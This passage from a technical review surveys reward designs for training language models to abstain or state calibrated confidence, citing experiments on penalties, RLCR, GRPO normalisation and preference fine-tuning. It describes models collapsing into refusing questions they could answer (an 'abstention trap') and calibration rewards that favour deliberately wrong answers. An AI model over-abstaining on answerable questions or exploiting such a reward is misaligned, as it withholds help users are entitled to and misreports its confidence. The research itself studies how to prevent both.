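| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model withholds about 10 more answers per hundred questions in the third row than in the second, and roughly 63% of those would have been right. A threshold between 0.5 and 0.75 should remove answers like these. Only about 13% of the answers newly withheld between the first and second rows would have been right, so at t = 0.25 the model was still guessing more than its reward justified.

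Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but they score models by right answers minus wrong ones, which sets t to 0.5. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model in the last row would score about 52 and the one in the middle row 49.

### Varying the penalty

*Honesty over Accuracy* found that frontier models hardly react to a penalty for errors stated in the prompt, and proposes building the penalty into training. Its method, reinforced hesitation, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error. Answering therefore scores better on average than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right exceeds t = λ/(1 + λ).

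The first experiment trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and errors fell below 2%.

With a penalty of 10 points per error, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training and later fell to 10%. The model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle. A better policy existed, but training failed to find it. The model trained with a penalty of 10 was right on more than 99% of the puzzles it answered, and answers that accurate would earn at least 0.79 points on average even with a penalty of 20.

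On MATH, a set of competition problems, the trade-off was more gradual. Without a penalty, Qwen3.5-4B gave false answers to 11.4% of problems. A penalty of 1 reduced this to 6.25%, with a loss of only about one right answer per hundred. A penalty of 10 reduced it to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of problems. About 88% of the additional answers it withheld would have been right, but with a penalty of 10 it is correct to withhold any answer with less than a 91% chance of being right. Whether a model abstains too much therefore depends on how harmful its errors are.

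A single model that read the penalty in its prompt would be more convenient than separately trained versions. When *Honesty over Accuracy* tried this on MATH, the abstention rate varied by only 8 points across the penalties, compared with 34 points for the separate versions. Another option is to ask the most cautious version first and pass the problems it abstains on to bolder versions. This gave 90% right answers with an average of 1.6 queries per problem, but the last version always answers, so false answers rose again to about 10%.

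### When models abstain too much

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran the three-way reward on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people typed into Google, and got worse results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on 54% of the questions and answered 35% correctly, down from 39%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 83% and answered 12% correctly, down from 23%.

They call the cause an abstention trap. Early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining scores higher in every such group, so the model abstains more, including on questions it could have learned to answer. Once all the responses in a group are abstentions, their rewards are equal and learning stops.

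Their remedy makes the reward for abstaining depend on the group of answers. If any answer in the group is right, abstaining earns −1, the same as an error. If none is right, abstaining earns 1. They also begin training with a right-or-wrong reward on some of the questions, so that the model learns to answer before it learns to abstain. Compared with the fixed three-way reward, this led Llama to answer 13 more questions per hundred, and about 60% of those additional answers were right. On biomedical questions, which it wasn't trained on, it answered 24 more per hundred and got 77% of them right. At t = 0.5 these additional answers were worth giving, so the fixed reward had made the model more cautious than that reward itself called for.

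Part of the change comes from a different threshold for abstaining. Suppose each attempt at a question has probability p of being correct, and the seven other attempts in the group all give answers. Abstaining is better than answering only if the chance that all seven are wrong, (1 − p)⁷, is greater than p, which requires p to be below about 0.2. The remedy therefore rewards more guessing than the fixed reward does, and on NaturalQuestions false answers rose from 11.5% to 16.7%. *TIAR* (2026) also adapts its reward to the difficulty of each question.

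The β penalty for drifting from the starting model may not prevent this kind of collapse, because training can get stuck far from the optimum that the amplification formula describes. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model answers with probability s, training changes its tendency to answer at a rate proportional to s(1 − s). This factor scales the effects of both the reward and the β penalty, so both nearly vanish when the model almost never answers and s is close to zero.

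In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions. Its median probability of answering a set of easy questions dropped from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps, although it was still right 94–97% of the time when made to answer. The probability stayed at 1.000 in a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, so the hard questions had taught the model to abstain on the easy ones. The probability also collapsed in a 7-billion-parameter model and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

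Che and colleagues designed the mixture so that answering everything would lose points on average, a condition their theory says is necessary for the collapse. Llama started with slightly more right answers than wrong ones in the CRAG experiment with documents, but with far more wrong ones in the rerun on NaturalQuestions. This may be why the same reward worked better on CRAG. It can't be the whole explanation, because Wei and colleagues' models also avoided complete refusal without documents, even though they started with more wrong answers than right in that setting.

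GRPO can also change the penalty without the developer noticing. It usually divides the difference between each answer's reward and the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer then scores −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. Once a model rarely answers, every penalty therefore acts like a penalty of 1, and t becomes 0.5. A developer who chose a penalty of 4.5 would have intended t to be 0.82. *Honesty over Accuracy* used a version of GRPO without this division.

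The mix of training questions matters too. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tested models that search for information before they answer. When 10% of the questions in reinforcement learning were unanswerable, the model refused 6% of test questions and got 48% right. When 30% were unanswerable, it refused 52% and got only 31% right. Better training data here means a suitable mix of questions, because a poor mix can undermine a sensible reward. A high reward for "I don't know" can also reduce honest attempts to answer, a risk that Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) discuss in *Honesty Is a Race*.

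### Why honest confidence pays

A model can also answer every question and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its reward is

1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²,

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q². If p is the chance that the answer is right, the average reward is

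p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The term (q − p)² is zero only when the stated confidence q equals the true chance p of being right, so the model loses reward by overstating or understating its confidence. With honest confidence, the average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, while stating 0.9 loses 0.27.

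The three-way reward is the special case in which the model may state only a confidence of 0 or 1. A right answer with confidence 1 earns 1, a wrong answer with confidence 1 loses 1, and any answer with confidence 0 earns 0, the same as an abstention.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives, in a general form, another connection between three-way rewards and RLCR. Suppose a right answer earns 2(1 − t), a wrong one loses 2t, and the model answers whenever q is at least t. Averaging these rewards over all thresholds between 0 and 1 gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for the whole range of penalties rather than for a single one, as a three-way reward does.

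Some rewards for calibration favor deliberately wrong answers. With the Brier term alone, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, loses 0.25 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence loses nothing. Adding a point for correctness fixes this for the Brier term but not for the logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, the honest answer would still average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, and the deliberately wrong one would get 0.

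### Calibration inside and outside the training task

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with accompanying paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from many questions so the right level of confidence would vary. They separately trained the same model on 15,000 mathematics problems.

In each cell, the first figure is for the training task and the second is the average for other tasks. AUC is again the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

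| Training task and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error, points | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 40% / 53% | 53 / 40 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, right-or-wrong | 63% / 54% | 37 / 46 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62% / 56% | 3 / 21 | 0.69 / 0.68 |
| Mathematics, before training | 56% / 48% | 39 / 45 | 0.56 / 0.53 |
| Mathematics, right-or-wrong | 73% / 53% | 26 / 49 | 0.47 / 0.52 |
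| Mathematics, RLCR | 73% / 51% | 10 / 25 | 0.67 / 0.60 |

RLCR made the model's confidence much more informative and reduced accuracy very little. After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The benefit of RLCR carried over to other tasks, but a calibration error of 21 to 25 points is still large, and an AUC of 0.60 means that confidence is only a modest guide to which answers to withhold.

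Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from the analysis of uncertainty that its models write before they state their confidence. Without that analysis, the RLCR model had a calibration error of 9 points on HotpotQA. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had an error of 37 points, and asking it for the same analysis reduced the error only to 34.

Damani and colleagues tried a short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR, using 500 examples with uncertainty analyses by DeepSeek-R1. On other tasks, the mathematics model's calibration error fell further, to 18 points, but its accuracy dropped from 51% to 44%. They suspect that the fine-tuning erased some of the model's knowledge.

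Unlike the corrections of Leng and colleagues, RLCR uses an answer key, so a convincing falsehood earns nothing for being convincing.

### From confidence to abstention

An RLCR model still produces a date when someone asks for an unlisted birthday. If it states a confidence of 1%, it isn't presenting the date as fact, but a user may overlook the number. In line with Gans's advice, a program can withhold every answer whose confidence is below the threshold t, which the developer can change without retraining the model.

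This approach also avoids the collapse into refusal, because the model can't abstain during training. Che and colleagues trained a model this way on the mixture that had caused the collapse. The share of questions it answered after thresholding rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But they read its confidence from its internal activity and didn't test confidence that the model writes out.

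One recommendation is to give correctness more weight than RLCR does. Under RLCR, raising the probability of a correct answer from 0 to 0.1 increases the average reward by only 0.01, which provides little incentive to improve on the hardest questions. If a correct answer earns an extra point, the increase is 0.11.

The comparison in *Honesty over Accuracy* favours the three-way reward instead. On MATH, a model similar to RLCR matched it when errors carried no penalty but did worse when they were penalised, especially when the penalty was high. One possible reason is that a high penalty requires fine distinctions between high confidence levels. With a penalty of 10, an answer with a 95% chance of being right is worth giving and one with a 90% chance isn't, but confusing the two worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0025. A developer who knows the penalty in advance may therefore do better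 to train for it, provided the model doesn't stop answering altogether.

Newer methods build on RLCR. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports better calibration with similar or higher accuracy on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

### Answers that no key can check

All these rewards depend on knowing whether an answer is right. Developers use preference labels largely for requests with no single right answer, such as advice or an essay. The rewards could still help with those requests if a model that learned to admit ignorance on factual questions also did so elsewhere.

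In one comparison, abstention learned from rewards transferred to a new task much better than abstention learned from supervised examples. After Wei and colleagues trained a Llama model with rewards on CRAG, it made fewer errors on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K (12.7%, down from 16.3%), and its accuracy rose slightly. A version trained instead on supervised examples relabelled "I don't know" abstained on 91% of these problems and solved only 2%. But like CRAG's questions, mathematics problems have definite answers, so the result is little evidence about essays.

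Long answers are also harder to reward for honest confidence. Two biographies of the same person may contain different claims, so a difference in their rewards mostly reflects which claims they include, not how honest their stated confidence is. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) attributes the poor performance of Brier rewards with GRPO on long texts to this problem. It instead builds pairs of answers in which one has corrected confidence levels, and uses DPO to train the model to prefer that one. Preference-based fine-tuning can therefore teach honest confidence when the preferences come from checking facts.

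*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) applies scoring rules to free text by having the model state its confidence after a whole report or after each sentence. The sentence-level reward depends on labeling every sentence as correct or incorrect. This is possible for X-ray descriptions, but many sentences in an essay or a piece of advice are neither correct nor incorrect.

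When there is no answer key, a developer could use a language model as the judge, but its mistakes would bring back some of the overconfidence. If the judge accepts a share m of false answers, a model with a chance p of being right earns the highest average reward by claiming a confidence of p + (1 − p)m instead of p. If m is 20%, a model with a 30% chance of being right earns the most by claiming 44%, and one with no chance of being right earns the most by claiming 20%.

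### Preference training afterwards

A developer may still want preference-based fine-tuning for tone and helpfulness after training a model to abstain. Experiments with ordinary models suggest that this could undo some of the benefit. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization in all four training recipes, by about 9 points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Preference training exaggerated the models' confidence but did not destroy the information in it. After rescaling each model's confidence, the calibration error was about the same as before preference training, and the AUC had barely changed.

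*Forward versus Backward* (2026) found that DPO had a larger effect on how often models detect their own errors. Before DPO, the model detected 67.8% of its errors when it checked its answers. After DPO, two differently trained versions detected 44.7% and 46.3%.

The choice of pairs may contribute to such losses. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that DPO worsened the calibration of Qwen3-4B, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the same data left it well calibrated. For TriviaQA and GSM8K, the rejected answer in each DPO pair was an empty string. A model trained on those pairs learns that answering is better than not answering, and it sees no false answers from which it could learn that abstaining is sometimes better.

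None of these experiments started from a model trained with a three-way reward or RLCR, so the size of the loss is unknown, but the amplification formula gives a rough estimate. After three-way training, Llama with documents gave false answers to 34% of the questions it didn't get right. If we assume that it didn't know the answers to any of those questions, a later preference stage with a reward gap equal to β would raise the share of false answers to about 58%, and a gap of five times β would raise it to 99%.

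The developer could instead do the three-way training last. A recipe like Tülu 3's already ends by rewarding verifiably correct answers, so scoring abstentions above errors would be a small change, though the developer would need to choose the mix of questions carefully.

It is harder to tell whether companies train their products this way. *TruthRL* comes mostly from researchers at Meta, which has published the code, but that is not evidence that Meta uses the method for its assistants.
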